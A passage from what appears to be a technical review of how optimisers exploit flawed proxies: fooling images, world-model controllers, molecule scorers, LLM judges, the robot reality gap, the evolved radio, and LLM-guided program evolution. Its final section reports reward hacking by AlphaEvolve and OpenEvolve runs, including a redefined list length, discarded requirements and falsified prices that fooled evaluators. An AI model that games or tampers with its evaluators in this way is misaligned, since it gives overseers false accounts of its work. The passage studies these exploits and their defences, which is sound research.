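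The experiments encoded pictures in two ways. When every pixel mutated separately, median confidence was only about 22% after 20,000 generations, although for 45 classes the search found pictures that the network labelled with at least 99% confidence. The second encoding used small networks that computed each pixel's colour from its position, which produced regular, repeating patterns. Median confidence reached 88% after 5,000 generations, similar to the figure for real photographs, but people would not have recognised the objects without being told the class.

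The second encoding had already produced recognisable objects on Picbreeder, a website where people choose which images breed. The network's score did not favour such pictures, because a classifier needs only the features that separate one class from the others. For example, the network labelled a pattern in the orange of a starfish and the blue of water as "starfish".

As a defence, Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 fooling images to the training data as a separate class and trained a new network. Images evolved against this network reached a median confidence of 12%, down from 88%. However, the network had partly learned to recognise the encoding, and it also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder images in the fooling class. As a surrogate, it would have rejected many of the pictures the experimenters wanted. The same defence failed for a network that classified handwritten digits. After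 15 rounds of retraining, fooling images made up a quarter of its training data, and evolution still found new ones that the network labelled with 99.99% confidence.

The search still found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes when it used the average score of three different networks. Networks trained on the same photographs tend to share weaknesses. When two networks differed only in their random starting weights, the second gave the same label to 64% of the images evolved for the first. It was less confident than the first for 97% of those images, so a second network's lower confidence would often have been some reason to doubt an image, even though its label was also wrong.

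Nguyen and colleagues also suggested a model that estimates how likely an image is to occur, so that the classifier's confidence would count for less on images unlike its training data. The estimate would serve as a learned measure of distance from that data, and the fitness function would penalize images that are far from it. They could not test the idea because the generative models of the time did not scale to such large images.

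### A controller evolved inside a learned game

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber replaced a whole environment with a learned model in *World Models* (2018). In their task, taken from the video game Doom, the player tries to survive fireballs shot by monsters across a room. The score was the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counted as solving the task.

The training data came from 10,000 recorded games in which the player moved at random. One neural network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next frame and whether the player would die. An evolution strategy then tuned the 1,088 parameters of a controller entirely inside the game simulated by these networks.

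In early experiments, the search found a controller whose movements kept the monsters from ever firing in some games. When a fireball started to form, the controller made it disappear by moving. No movement in the real game does this. The controller also received the predicting network's internal state as input, which made it easier for the search to find ways of manipulating the predictions.

Ha and Schmidhuber made the learned game less predictable by raising its "temperature", a setting that controls how much randomness goes into each predicted frame. They evolved a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one in 100 real games.

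| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player that moved at random scored 210 in the real game. At the lowest temperature, the monsters in the learned game did not shoot, no matter what the controller did. This fault differs from the vanishing fireballs because a controller could score well without exploiting anything. Almost any controller scored close to the maximum, so selection could barely distinguish between them. Raising the temperature added randomness, which brought the fireballs back and made it harder to rely on flaws in the model, but too much randomness made the game too hard to learn.

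A designer who looked only at the learned game would have chosen the temperature of 0.10, which gave the worst controller of the five. The experimenters could identify the best setting because real games of Doom are easy to run, and they played 500 for this comparison. A task with more demanding evaluations might not allow that many. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber recommend repeatedly collecting data in the real environment with the current controller and refitting the model, as in the surrogate loop. They also say that uncertainty estimates help with the problem but don't fully solve it.

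The Doom experiment is old, but its method has become more common. Dharna and colleagues point out that more and more training environments are learned models.

### Molecules that satisfy only one model

Drug designers use models that predict biological activity to search for molecules, because making and testing a molecule is slow. *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, by Philipp Renz and colleagues (2019), tested whether such searches exploit their scoring model. *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, by Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), repeated the experiment and disputed its interpretation.

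Renz and colleagues split each of three public data sets in half and trained three classifiers per data set to predict the same property. The first learned from one half, a "model control" learned from the same half with a different random seed, and a "data control" learned from the other half. All three predicted the property about equally well. Three search methods, including a genetic algorithm, then looked for molecules that the first classifier scored highly. As the search went on, that score rose, while the two control scores lagged far behind and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the searches were exploiting quirks of one model and its data, and suggested stopping a search once the control scores stop rising.

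Langevin and colleagues tested whether the classifiers agreed on ordinary molecules, which no search had optimised. They held out a tenth of each data set, added chemically similar variants to get smoother estimates, and compared the scores. The classifiers gave different scores even to these molecules. In one data set, the molecules that the first classifier scored highest, between 0.5 and 0.6, scored below 0.2 on the data control. A search that found more such molecules would therefore show a large gap without exploiting anything new. This initial disagreement could explain the full size of the gaps in the repeated experiment.

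In their reply, Langevin and colleagues attribute the gap to small, noisy data sets of 667 to 842 molecules each, of which only 40 to 140 were active. The gap therefore looks mostly like regressional Goodhart, since a second model does not repeat all of the first one's errors. They concede that their result does not rule out exploitation as well.

They also built two tasks on which the classifiers agreed from the start, and the gap largely disappeared. But in these tasks they also started the searches from molecules in the same data set as the training data, instead of a random sample of a large chemical database. Agreement between classifiers may therefore not be enough if a search starts far from the training data. A designer who relies on a single classifier faces much the same risk under either explanation, because a high score overstates how active the molecule is likely to be.

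Even in the improved tasks, some searches produced molecules a chemist would reject, with repeated nitrogen-rich rings or long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds. The control classifiers could not flag these because they predicted activity from the same kind of chemical features as the first classifier and had no information about whether anyone could make the molecule. Nobody in this dispute tested the new molecules in a laboratory, so none of the three scores was a ground-truth evaluation.

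Chemists still consider the problem unresolved. According to *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery*, a flawed score is much more dangerous when it guides the search than when it only ranks finished molecules. The paper recommends adding basic chemical constraints to the score, such as limits on a molecule's properties and filters for unwanted structures.

### Language models as judges

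Language models now score candidates that have no simple numerical measure, such as stories or research ideas. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) evolved texts for a quality-diversity archive and used a language model to judge the quality and category of each text. (Wrong category judgments can fill an archive with mislabelled candidates, as happened with one collection of puzzles.) Human readers rated texts from across the archive. In some cases, the model's score no longer reliably predicted human ratings above a certain fitness, and people may have preferred texts with slightly lower scores. This problem was more frequent with some search methods than with others.

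A judge can look accurate in a general test and still be useless for selection. Suppose some questions are easier than others, so that average answer quality varies between questions with a standard deviation of 3, while answers to the same question vary with a standard deviation of 1. A judge that gave every answer its question's average quality would have a correlation of 0.95 with true quality across all the answers, but would do no better than chance at picking the best answer to a given question. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examines this kind of mismatch, using both scores from 0 to 100 and direct comparisons between two answers.

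The winner's curse can also distort comparisons between people and models. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) compares a research question based on a human-written paper with the best-scoring of five questions from a language model. If a judge's scores were pure noise without ties, the best of the five would still win five times out of six (83%). The study also reports a stricter result that requires two judges to agree, but with two independent noisy judges the language model would still win 69% of the time.

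Comparing candidates directly is often less noisy than scoring them one by one. In *Elo-Evolve* (2026), which trains language models through pairwise competition, the judge's separate scores had almost no relation to expert judgements. When two responses differed by a single step in quality, direct comparison picked the better one 55.1% of the time, which is still close to chance, but its estimated noise was 4.5 times lower than that of separate scores. If the errors were independent, a majority vote would need about 160 comparisons to choose correctly 90% of the time, and about 20 times as many judgements with the noisier method.

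These measurements used fixed sets of responses, whereas a search can produce new ones that suit the judge. In one evolutionary search for test prompts, the prompts evolved to fool the model scoring them, and judging by comparison was less vulnerable to this. But comparison does not remove a consistent bias. If a judge favours long texts, the longer text will tend to win each comparison, and a majority vote will make that outcome more certain.

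## Simulators, physical tests and the reality gap

Like a learned model, a hand-built simulator makes wrong predictions for some candidates, and a search can find them. Most robot controllers still evolve in simulation, because trials on a physical robot are slow and expensive and, as Lehman notes, can damage the robot and its surroundings. When the search ends, the designer copies the best controller to the real robot, where it often performs much worse than it did in simulation. Roboticists call this difference in performance the reality gap.

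Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, point out that most engineers know roughly where their simulation tools go wrong and avoid relying on those parts. An evolutionary algorithm has no such knowledge, so if simulated feet grip the floor better than real ones, mutations that use the extra grip raise fitness and spread. Feldt's braking programs exploited a bug in the arithmetic, but ordinary simplifications are enough to cause a reality gap.

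### A four-legged robot in simulation and reality

Mouret and colleagues measured the reality gap on a four-legged robot with eight motors. Each motor swung back and forth in a regular wave. Two numbers between 0 and 1 determined the whole gait, one setting the angle around which the legs swung and the other the size of the swing. Fitness was the distance covered in ten seconds. Over ten searches, the best gaits covered 1,294 mm on average in simulation but only 411 mm on the real robot. Distances also varied much more on the real robot, with a standard deviation of 425 mm compared with 55 mm in simulation, so some gaits transferred far better than others.

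Most of the gap came from known weaknesses of such simulators. They model slipping feet poorly, and their small errors grow quickly when a gait keeps the robot off balance.

With only two numbers to vary, the team could map fitness over all possible gaits, using 5,500 trials in simulation and 5,500 on the robot. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one had one important peak. The two maps agreed on high fitness in only a small area. In one corner, gaits scored very well in simulation and very badly in reality, so a search that climbed that peak would produce a gait that was useless on the robot. But many gaits covered more than 900 mm in both, about as far as gaits tuned by hand, so the simulator could find a working gait if the search stayed in the right area.

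### Lower scores and reversed rankings

A controller that does worse in reality than in simulation may still be the right choice. If every gait covers 30% less ground on the real robot, the ranking stays the same, so selection picks the same parents and the winner is still the best gait available. But if gait A covers 1,300 mm in simulation and 400 mm in reality, while gait B covers 1,000 mm in simulation and 900 mm in reality, selection favours A although B is better. Ligot and Birattari (2022), in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, call this a rank inversion. A simulator that causes many rank inversions is a misspecified proxy.

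Ligot and Birattari measured how often simulation ranks controllers correctly. They collected 1,021 controllers for swarms of small wheeled robots from seven earlier studies, which had tested every controller on physical robots. The studies covered 18 design methods and 45 missions. Ligot and Birattari compared 43,520 pairs of controllers, each pair from the same study. In the simulator used to develop the controllers, the one that performed better on physical robots scored higher in only 47% of pairs. Choosing by simulation lost, on average, 26% of the better controller's real performance.

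The 47% figure may understate how useful the simulator is. Most controllers had only one physical trial, so luck decided some of the comparisons. Some missions also have small whole-number scores, and ties could push the figure below 50%. More importantly, the controllers were finished designs, and most had won a search in that simulator. Selection weakens the correlation between score and true value, so a simulator that cannot rank the winners may still have separated good candidates from bad ones early in the search.

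### Adding noise to features that cannot be trusted

In the mid-1990s Nick Jakobi and colleagues at the University of Sussex proposed using noise to stop evolution from exploiting a simulator's errors. The designer first decides which features of the simulator match reality well enough and leaves those alone, then varies the rest at random between trials. Each controller's score is its average over several trials. A controller that depends on an unreliable feature does well in some trials and badly in others, which lowers its average.

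Suppose gait A covers 1,300 mm on a floor with good grip and 300 mm on a slippery one, while gait B covers 900 mm and 800 mm. If the simulated floor always has good grip, A scores higher. If half the trials use the slippery floor, B scores higher, averaging 850 mm to A's 800 mm. The designer doesn't need to know how slippery the real floor is, as long as the simulated range includes it.

Jakobi had some success with a six-legged robot. But Mouret and colleagues object that Jakobi gave no general method for choosing which features to vary, or by how much, so the designer has to run many experiments to tune the noise. They consider this especially hard for walking robots, because every gait depends on the unreliable feature, the contact between foot and ground.

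The type of noise matters as well as the amount. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* compared the usual model, in which each sensor has its own independent error, with one in which sensors partly share their errors. Controllers evolved with partly shared errors transferred better to the real robot. One likely reason is that a controller can average out independent errors by combining several sensors, but cannot average out a change in the room's lighting that affects all the sensors at once.

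### Learning which behaviours transfer

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux left the simulator unchanged and used a few physical trials to learn where to trust it. Their "transferability function" takes a description of a candidate and predicts how closely its simulated behaviour will match its real behaviour.

For the four-legged robot, the search began with 40 gaits, each described by the distance the robot covered in simulation, the average height of its centre and the direction it faced at the end. Every 20 generations, the algorithm took the gait that differed most from the others, ran it on the real robot, and measured how far the real path departed from the simulated one. It then estimated the mismatch for every other gait from these measurements, giving more weight to measured gaits with similar descriptions.

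The search treated distance in simulation and predicted match with reality as two objectives, and favoured gaits that no other gait beat on both. Predicted match alone would have rewarded standing still, because a robot that stands still behaves the same way in simulation and reality. After 200 generations, the experimenters took the gait that went farthest in simulation among those whose predicted match was above a chosen threshold. The whole search used 8,000 simulated evaluations and about ten physical trials.

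The team compared the transferability approach with four other methods, running each at least ten times. It gave the longest distances on the real robot, close to those in simulation. Evolving directly on the robot, with 20 physical trials, did worse. So did evolving in simulation and then adjusting the winner in ten small steps on the robot, although the adjustments helped. A surrogate trained to predict real distance beat simulation alone but was not significantly better than evolving on the robot.

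Mouret and colleagues attribute the surrogate's weaker result to its harder learning task. To predict how far a gait will go, the surrogate must in effect learn the physics of walking from about ten examples. Predicting where an existing simulator fails can be much easier. For instance, simulated robots sometimes bounce unrealistically high when they hit the ground, and a simple height limit would identify those gaits.

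The method rejects good gaits that the simulator models badly. The search did not find the best gaits on the real robot, which covered about 1,500 mm. The task was also easy, with two numbers to set and many good solutions, so ten trials may be far too few for a neural network with hundreds of connections. Mouret and colleagues report similar results in a second experiment based on a maze, and *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire* (2013) used the approach to evolve a collection of walking gaits in a single search.

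### Longer searches and worse robots

Swarm researchers at the Université Libre de Bruxelles have treated the reality gap as a form of overfitting, in which the simulator serves as the test cases. If they are right, controllers should keep improving in simulation but get worse in reality when the search runs for too long.

Birattari, Delhaisse and colleagues (2016) tested this prediction in *Observing the Effects of Overdesign in the Automatic Design of Control Software*, using 20 e-pucks, wheeled robots about 7 cm across. The robots had four minutes to gather on either of two black patches, and fitness was the share of robots on the patch with more robots at the end. A neural network with 50 adjustable parameters controlled each robot. In each generation, the search tested 100 networks ten times each in simulation, kept the best 20 and replaced the rest with mutated copies of them.

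A search of 256 generations needs 256,000 trials, which would take almost two years on the real robots. The team ran 30 such searches in simulation and saved the best network from each after 4, 16, 64 and 256 generations. They then gave each of the 120 networks one new trial in simulation and one on the robots.

Between generations 64 and 256, which took three-quarters of the computing time, the networks came to perform better in simulation but worse on real robots. Both changes were statistically significant. Lucky scores cannot explain the improvement in simulation, because the networks were retested in new simulated trials.

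Birattari and colleagues call this overdesign and suggest that stopping early could prevent it. They describe the result as preliminary because it comes from one design method and one task. The checkpoints were also too far apart to show exactly when real performance peaked, and the timing would probably differ with another robot or simulator. To stop at the right moment, a designer therefore has to test some controllers on the robots along the way, with several trials at each checkpoint because a single trial is noisy.

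### Neural networks and ready-made modules

Another remedy for overfitting is to restrict what the search can produce. *AutoMoDe* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2012) builds controllers from prewritten modules. One later version, Chocolate, has six behaviours, such as moving towards a light or away from other robots, and six conditions for switching between them, such as reaching a black floor. The search chooses the modules, connects them and tunes their settings. It cannot produce a behaviour that depends on the simulator's exact friction unless one of the modules already depends on it.

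Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, compared Chocolate with nine ways of evolving neural networks, including several well-regarded evolutionary algorithms. Each method produced ten controllers for each of five missions, with 200,000 simulated trials per design. The team ran the controllers on 20 real e-pucks. The baseline was a random walk in which robots drive straight and turn when they meet an obstacle.

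In simulation, the neural networks did about as well as Chocolate, and sometimes better. On the real robots, they did significantly worse than Chocolate and only slightly better than the random walk. The small differences between the neural methods in simulation also disappeared, so nobody could have chosen the best method from the simulated results. All the methods had used simulator noise and random starting positions, so these standard precautions were not enough.

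The random walk performed almost the same in simulation and on the real robots. Hasselmann and colleagues take this as evidence that the simulator was reasonably accurate and that the networks had overfitted to it. Another possible reason for the similar performance is that driving straight and turning at obstacles depends little on physical detail. Videos of the experiments showed real robots getting stuck against walls and each other where simulated ones slid past, which would harm some strategies much more than others.

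Hasselmann and colleagues credit Chocolate's success to its small design space. That is plausible, but Chocolate also used a different search algorithm, and engineers who knew the robots wrote its modules. A small set of badly chosen modules might not have transferred at all. Chocolate is limited to missions its modules can accomplish, whereas a neural network could in principle learn a behaviour nobody had thought to write.

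### A second simulator as a mock reality

Because physical trials are expensive, researchers have looked for a substitute. Ligot and Birattari test finished controllers in a second, different simulator, which they call a pseudo-reality. If a controller relies on peculiarities of the first simulator, its score should fall in the second. *Iterative improvement in the automatic modular design of robot swarms* used a pseudo-reality made by changing the simulator's noise settings.

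The second simulator does not have to be more realistic than the first. Ligot and Birattari showed this by designing 80 new controllers, half in each simulator, and running them all on robots. Neural networks lost 81% of their performance when designed in the first simulator and 86% when designed in the second. Chocolate's controllers lost 29% and 25%. The second simulator evaluated the original controllers more accurately only because no search had yet fitted controllers to it.

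On the 1,021 existing controllers, the mock reality predicted real performance much more accurately, but identified the better of two controllers only slightly more often. The table shows how often each simulator did so. The three families are neural networks, modular controllers and controllers written by people.

| Pairs compared | Original simulator | Mock reality |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 47% | 54% |
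| Both controllers from the same family | 45% | 46% |
| Controllers from different families | 51% | 67% |

Tests in the mock reality often correctly predicted that a neural network would perform worse in reality than a modular controller. The original simulator had predicted about six times the real performance for a typical neural network, while its predictions for modular and human-written controllers were off by about 30%. The mock reality was little help in predicting which of two neural networks would perform better.

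This limits its use for early stopping, which Ligot and Birattari suggest. To decide when to stop, the designer has to compare controllers from the same search, which always belong to the same family. The mock reality might still detect a decline in average performance over many controllers, even if it cannot rank two of them. A designer could test this with little effort by applying a mock reality to networks saved at different generations for which real results already exist.

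Building a good mock reality also requires some physical data. Ligot and Birattari chose their mock reality by hand so that it reproduced performance losses already seen on real robots, for two design methods and two missions. Taking the median result from 30 randomly varied simulators worked almost as well and picked the better controller in 53% of pairs, but they tuned the range of variation on the same earlier results.

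The second simulator can instead be used during the search. Eaton (2016), in *Bridging the Reality Gap*, used two simulators to evolve whole-body movements for a humanoid robot. A controller that has to score well in both cannot rely on an error that only one of them has, but it can still rely on errors they share. Because both simulators are used for selection, neither can serve as a held-out test.

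More recent work has improved methods for handling the reality gap but has not removed the need for physical tests. *Towards applied swarm robotics*, a 2025 review, says that a better understanding of the gap has made design methods more robust, and describes hybrids that combine evolution with ready-made modules. The 2026 collection by Dharna and colleagues still includes exploits of flawed training environments. Hasselmann and colleagues found that advanced search algorithms transferred no better than a basic one, which suggests that better search algorithms will not solve the problem.

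### The evolved radio

Evolving on physical hardware avoids simulator errors because every candidate runs on the real device. But the tests still take place in one laboratory, on particular equipment, and a candidate can come to depend on those conditions. Stock and Gorochowski (2024), in *Open-endedness in synthetic biology*, define the reality gap broadly enough to include this dependence. In their field, designs that work in the laboratory often fail in use.

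The best-known example comes from an experiment by Paul Layzell, which Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal, with a frequency of 25 kHz. Engineers normally set the frequency with a capacitor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so he tried to evolve a circuit without any. The search connected ten transistors through a board of programmable switches and measured each circuit's output directly. It scored the circuits as follows:

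fitness = a + k × (f_min/f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|) if f is above 60 Hz, and

fitness = a otherwise.

Here, a is the strength of the output signal, f is its average frequency, f_target is 25 kHz and k is a constant. The equipment took 20 readings, 100 microseconds apart, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies among them. The ratio f_min/f_max rewards a steady frequency, and the last bracket is largest when the frequency is exactly 25 kHz.

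The first term rewards any strong signal, even noise. Layzell added it because transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so a search that rewarded only oscillation would have had nothing to select. He also foresaw that circuits could pick up the 50 Hz hum of British mains electricity, and the 60 Hz limit stopped them from earning frequency points that way.

Half of the 20 searches produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored highly, but when Layzell examined them with an oscilloscope, he saw weak signals whose frequency changed rapidly. Instead of generating a signal, these circuits had apparently amplified radio waves from computers in the laboratory, which stayed steady enough over the 2 milliseconds of measurement to earn a good score. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. In many of the circuits that did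 not oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand near.

This was possible because the fitness function rewarded amplifiers and the laboratory, which was also part of the evaluator, supplied signals to amplify. Measuring for longer would have exposed circuits whose frequency drifted, but not a circuit that happened to receive a steady signal. Moving the board to a room without computers would have exposed both kinds of circuit.

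A simulated search would not have evolved a radio, because nobody would have thought to simulate the nearby computers whose signals the circuit picked up. Bird and Layzell argue more generally that experimenters simulate only the parts of the environment they consider relevant, whereas a physical circuit can respond to anything around it. They value this freedom because it lets evolution invent new kinds of sensor. For someone who wants an oscillator, however, physical tests remove the simulator's errors but give evolution far more to exploit.

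Even the successful oscillators depended on their surroundings. Replacing the transistors with others of the same type changed the frequency by up to 30%. Some circuits stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again, with the iron on or off, only after the computer reset the switches in their original order. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope measuring them as part of their wiring and failed without it. Bird and Layzell could not fully explain how the oscillators worked, a difficulty that Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) describes as common with evolved designs. This makes it hard to list in advance the conditions a circuit needs.

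### Thompson's circuit

Adrian Thompson had met the same problem in 1996, when he evolved a circuit on one corner of a reconfigurable chip to tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one. The circuit had no clock or timer, which a conventional design would need. According to Bird and Layzell, it relied on a subtle electrical property of the chip, possibly stray capacitance, that delayed different frequencies by different amounts. Five of its 37 logic cells had no connection to the rest, yet the circuit failed without them. Effects this small vary between chips of the same model and change with temperature, so the circuit depended on the chip and conditions in which it had evolved.

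The remedy, similar to Jakobi's, is to vary whatever the finished device should not depend on. A designer can test each circuit on several chips, at several temperatures and in more than one room, and select on the average or the worst result. This would have added little time for Layzell's circuits, because setting the switches, waiting for the circuit to settle and measuring it together took about 8 milliseconds. For a robot whose trial lasts several minutes, testing every candidate under ten sets of conditions would use up the time available to most projects.

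Designers can also forbid circuits from using analogue effects, as conventional engineering rules do. Bird and Layzell accept that such constraints make evolved circuits easier to understand, but the constraints also rule out unconventional designs. Thompson's circuit broke those rules and used less of the chip than a conventional design would have.

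## When a language model writes the mutations

Most random changes to a working program break it. Evolutionary coding agents such as AlphaEvolve have a language model write the changes instead, which lets them improve programs hundreds of lines long. They have found new mathematical constructions and faster algorithms, but also exploits that random changes would almost never produce, including a program that redefined the length of a list.

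### How AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve work

An AlphaEvolve user describes the problem in ordinary language and supplies an initial program and an evaluation function. The initial program is usually a simple solution that works badly. According to Bäuerle and colleagues, AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluation function.

OpenEvolve is an open-source system that closely resembles AlphaEvolve. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, describe one cycle of its search:

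1. The system picks a parent program from a MAP-Elites archive, with better odds for programs that are recent or score highly.
2. It builds a prompt from the task, the parent's code and three to five other programs in the archive.
3. The language model replies with an edit, which gives the lines to replace and the new lines.
4. The system applies the edit to the parent.
5. The evaluator checks that the new program runs and gives it a small test, then a larger one if it does well enough.
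6. The program enters the archive if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the program already there.

The archive sorts programs by length and by how different their code is. Several populations, called islands, evolve side by side and occasionally exchange programs. In one run of 1,500 cycles, about 12% of the edited programs passed the tests and entered the archive.

The evolving program can search for a solution instead of being one, and Georgiev and colleagues mostly evolved programs of this kind. The evaluator gives each program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction found so far. One slow call to the language model can produce a program that quickly searches through millions of constructions.

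### What informed edits add

A language model can change several parts of a program in one edit. For example, it can add a variable, use it in three functions and adjust the final output. Random mutation would have to make these changes separately, and selection would discard the program if any intermediate version scored worse. Edits by a language model therefore make both complicated solutions and complicated exploits easier to reach.

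The model also draws on what it learned in training. Cheng and colleagues found that one evolved program balanced the load on a set of processors with Hamilton's method, an eighteenth-century rule for dividing seats in the US Congress among the states. Another program ordered database transactions with a scheme that resembles a voting system. In a third case, OpenEvolve started from a random scheduler and arrived at the best published algorithm, probably because the model's training data included the paper describing it.

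A short hint can have a large effect too. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets, a kind of geometric construction, and got mediocre results. They reran the search, mentioning in the prompt that sets of a certain smaller size were possible. The results improved immediately, and AlphaEvolve eventually reached that size.

Training data also contains a lot of code that tests other code, including many examples of how evaluators measure a list, handle an error or read a setting. A language model's edits can draw on these examples, while random mutation can find an evaluator's weaknesses only by chance.

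### Exploits in evolved programs

One of the 11 mathematicians in Bäuerle and colleagues' study reported that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and redefined its length. An evaluator might count the points in a construction by checking the length of the list that contains them. These programs are written in Python, where a program can define its own type of list and set the number returned as its length, so a list of ten points can have a stated length of a million.

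This is tampering, and it works even though AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluation function, because the evaluator runs code that the candidate supplied. A designer can prevent this exploit by having each program write its result as plain numbers, from which the evaluator builds its own list.

Bäuerle and colleagues call reward hacking a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments. One participant said that when a search seemed to be doing well, it was often cheating. The researchers relied on interviews and messages and did not report how often reward hacking occurred.

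Other exploits leave out part of the task. A language model stores intermediate results for each token (a word or part of a word) in its prompt. For a long prompt, this store, called the KV cache, can take up more memory than the model itself. Poudel and colleagues evolved policies for deciding which entries to discard and scored each policy by how well the model then answered questions about long texts.

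The policies were supposed to discard 83% of the cache entries. In two of four runs, the best program scored 95.6, as high as a model with its full cache. Both programs ranked the entries by importance but then kept all of them, because a mutation had deleted the few characters of code that cut the list down to the top entries. The evaluator did not count how many entries remained. The corrected programs scored 68.2 and 27.0 at 88% compression. The best policy from the whole project scored 84.6.

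Cheng and colleagues evolved a load balancer for a "mixture of experts", a language model made of many smaller networks, called experts, that run on different processors. The balancer determines how many copies of each expert to make and where to put them. One evolved balancer gave 97% of the experts zero weight, which made the remaining load easy to balance but left most of the model unused. The researchers then required at least one copy of every expert.

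A person who writes a cache policy or a load balancer would not normally need to be told to discard entries or to keep all the experts in use, so designers can easily forget to check these requirements. Checking them often takes little computation, since the evaluator only has to count the entries or the experts.

It is hard to tell how much the model's knowledge of evaluators contributed to each exploit. Deleting a few characters is an ordinary programming mistake, and selection would spread it as it would a random mutation. A list that returns a false length is much harder to write by accident, but the code alone does not show that the model was aiming for a false score. Researchers would need to examine the reasoning that accompanied the edit, or test whether such edits become more common when the prompt describes the evaluator.

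### Exploits in 600 logged runs

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, provide better evidence of how often exploits win. They examined 600 runs in which GPT-5 mini wrote the edits. The runs covered five tasks and three search methods, with 40 runs per method on each task and 200 programs per run. The methods were OpenEvolve; EvoX, which also evolves its own rule for choosing parents; and AdaEvolve, which adapts its search as it goes.

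Three of the tasks came from computer systems. PRISM schedules requests to language models, Cloudcast plans how to send data between cloud regions at low cost, and transaction scheduling orders database operations so that they finish quickly. The other two were geometry problems. One was packing circles into a square, and the other was the Heilbronn problem of placing points in a triangle so that no three of them form a very small triangle.

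On transaction scheduling, the best AdaEvolve program scored about five times as high as the best program from a baseline without evolution, but it scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. A schedule with three transactions finishes almost at once, and the scorer did not check whether the other 297 were included.

Oved and colleagues re-ran the best programs to see what they had done. The table lists each fault that the scorers accepted and the number of runs whose best program had it. Seven of the best Cloudcast programs would not run again, which left 113.

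| Task | Fault that the scorer accepted | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | Placed only 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Cloudcast | Sent no data | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | Reported a false price | 2 of 113 |
| PRISM | Served only 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Circle packing | None found | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn | None found | 0 of 120 |

The scheduling exploit was rare, but it spread widely once it appeared. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used it, and more than a third of all candidates had the same score. Selection produces this kind of takeover when one candidate outscores all the others.

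The exploit affected three of 120 runs, each with 200 programs, so it seems to have arisen about once per 8,000 programs. At that rate, someone who does three runs has a 93% chance of missing it. Someone who does 40 runs and reports the best program has a 64% chance of reporting the exploit. Cheng and colleagues repeated each experiment three times, which is enough to compare typical results but not to find exploits this rare.

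The Cloudcast programs with false prices were harder to catch. Cloudcast's simulator calculated the price from network data that the program submitted, so a program could deliver everything and still show a fraction of the true cost. Running the program again gave the same false price. Oved and colleagues found the fault only by comparing the submitted network with the real one.

The re-runs took little computation, about six per run instead of 200, because the researchers went through each run's programs in order and re-ran a program only if its score beat the best valid score so far. They recommend recording a measure of completeness, such as the number of transactions placed, for every candidate during the search, which would have made the re-runs unnecessary.

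### Evolution and independent sampling at equal cost

Oved and colleagues used independent sampling as their baseline, with the same language model writing 8,000 programs for each task from the task description alone. Researchers often use this comparison to test whether evolution helps, and they usually let both methods generate the same number of programs.

That comparison favours evolution, because an evolutionary edit uses more tokens than an independent sample. Its prompt includes the parent program and part of the archive, both of which grow during the search. Each new program took about 23,000 tokens with OpenEvolve, 27,000 with EvoX and 34,000 with AdaEvolve, while an independent sample took between 4,000 and 6,000. The same number of tokens therefore allows nearly six times as many attempts with independent sampling.

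Removing the exploits changed the transaction scheduling results much more than counting tokens did. AdaEvolve's best score was 5.06 times that of sampling whether the researchers matched the number of programs or tokens, because the search had found the exploit early. After the audit, the ratio at equal tokens was 1.02. OpenEvolve's ratio fell from 1.14 to 1.02, while EvoX, whose best programs all placed every transaction, stayed at 1.04. Someone choosing a method by unaudited score would have picked AdaEvolve, which had no real advantage on this task.

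With exploits removed and costs matched, evolution beat sampling by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method. The other three were all on the Heilbronn problem, where repeated edits to a good program kept improving it. The next table gives the range of evolution's advantage across the three methods, first with GPT-5 mini and then with a second language model.

| Task | GPT-5 mini | Second model |
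|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 23% to 28% | 17% to 26% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Circle packing | 1% to 4% | 1% to 7% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Transaction scheduling | 2% to 4% | 15% to 25% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Cloudcast | −1% to 5% | 53% to 59% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| PRISM | 0% | 6% to 15% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

Evolution had a small advantage with GPT-5 mini, but it did clearly better with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same tasks, again after the researchers had removed the exploits. The small advantage is therefore not a general result about evolutionary search. Gemini 2.5 Flash also produced no winning exploit on transaction scheduling, though three of its best Cloudcast programs reported false prices.

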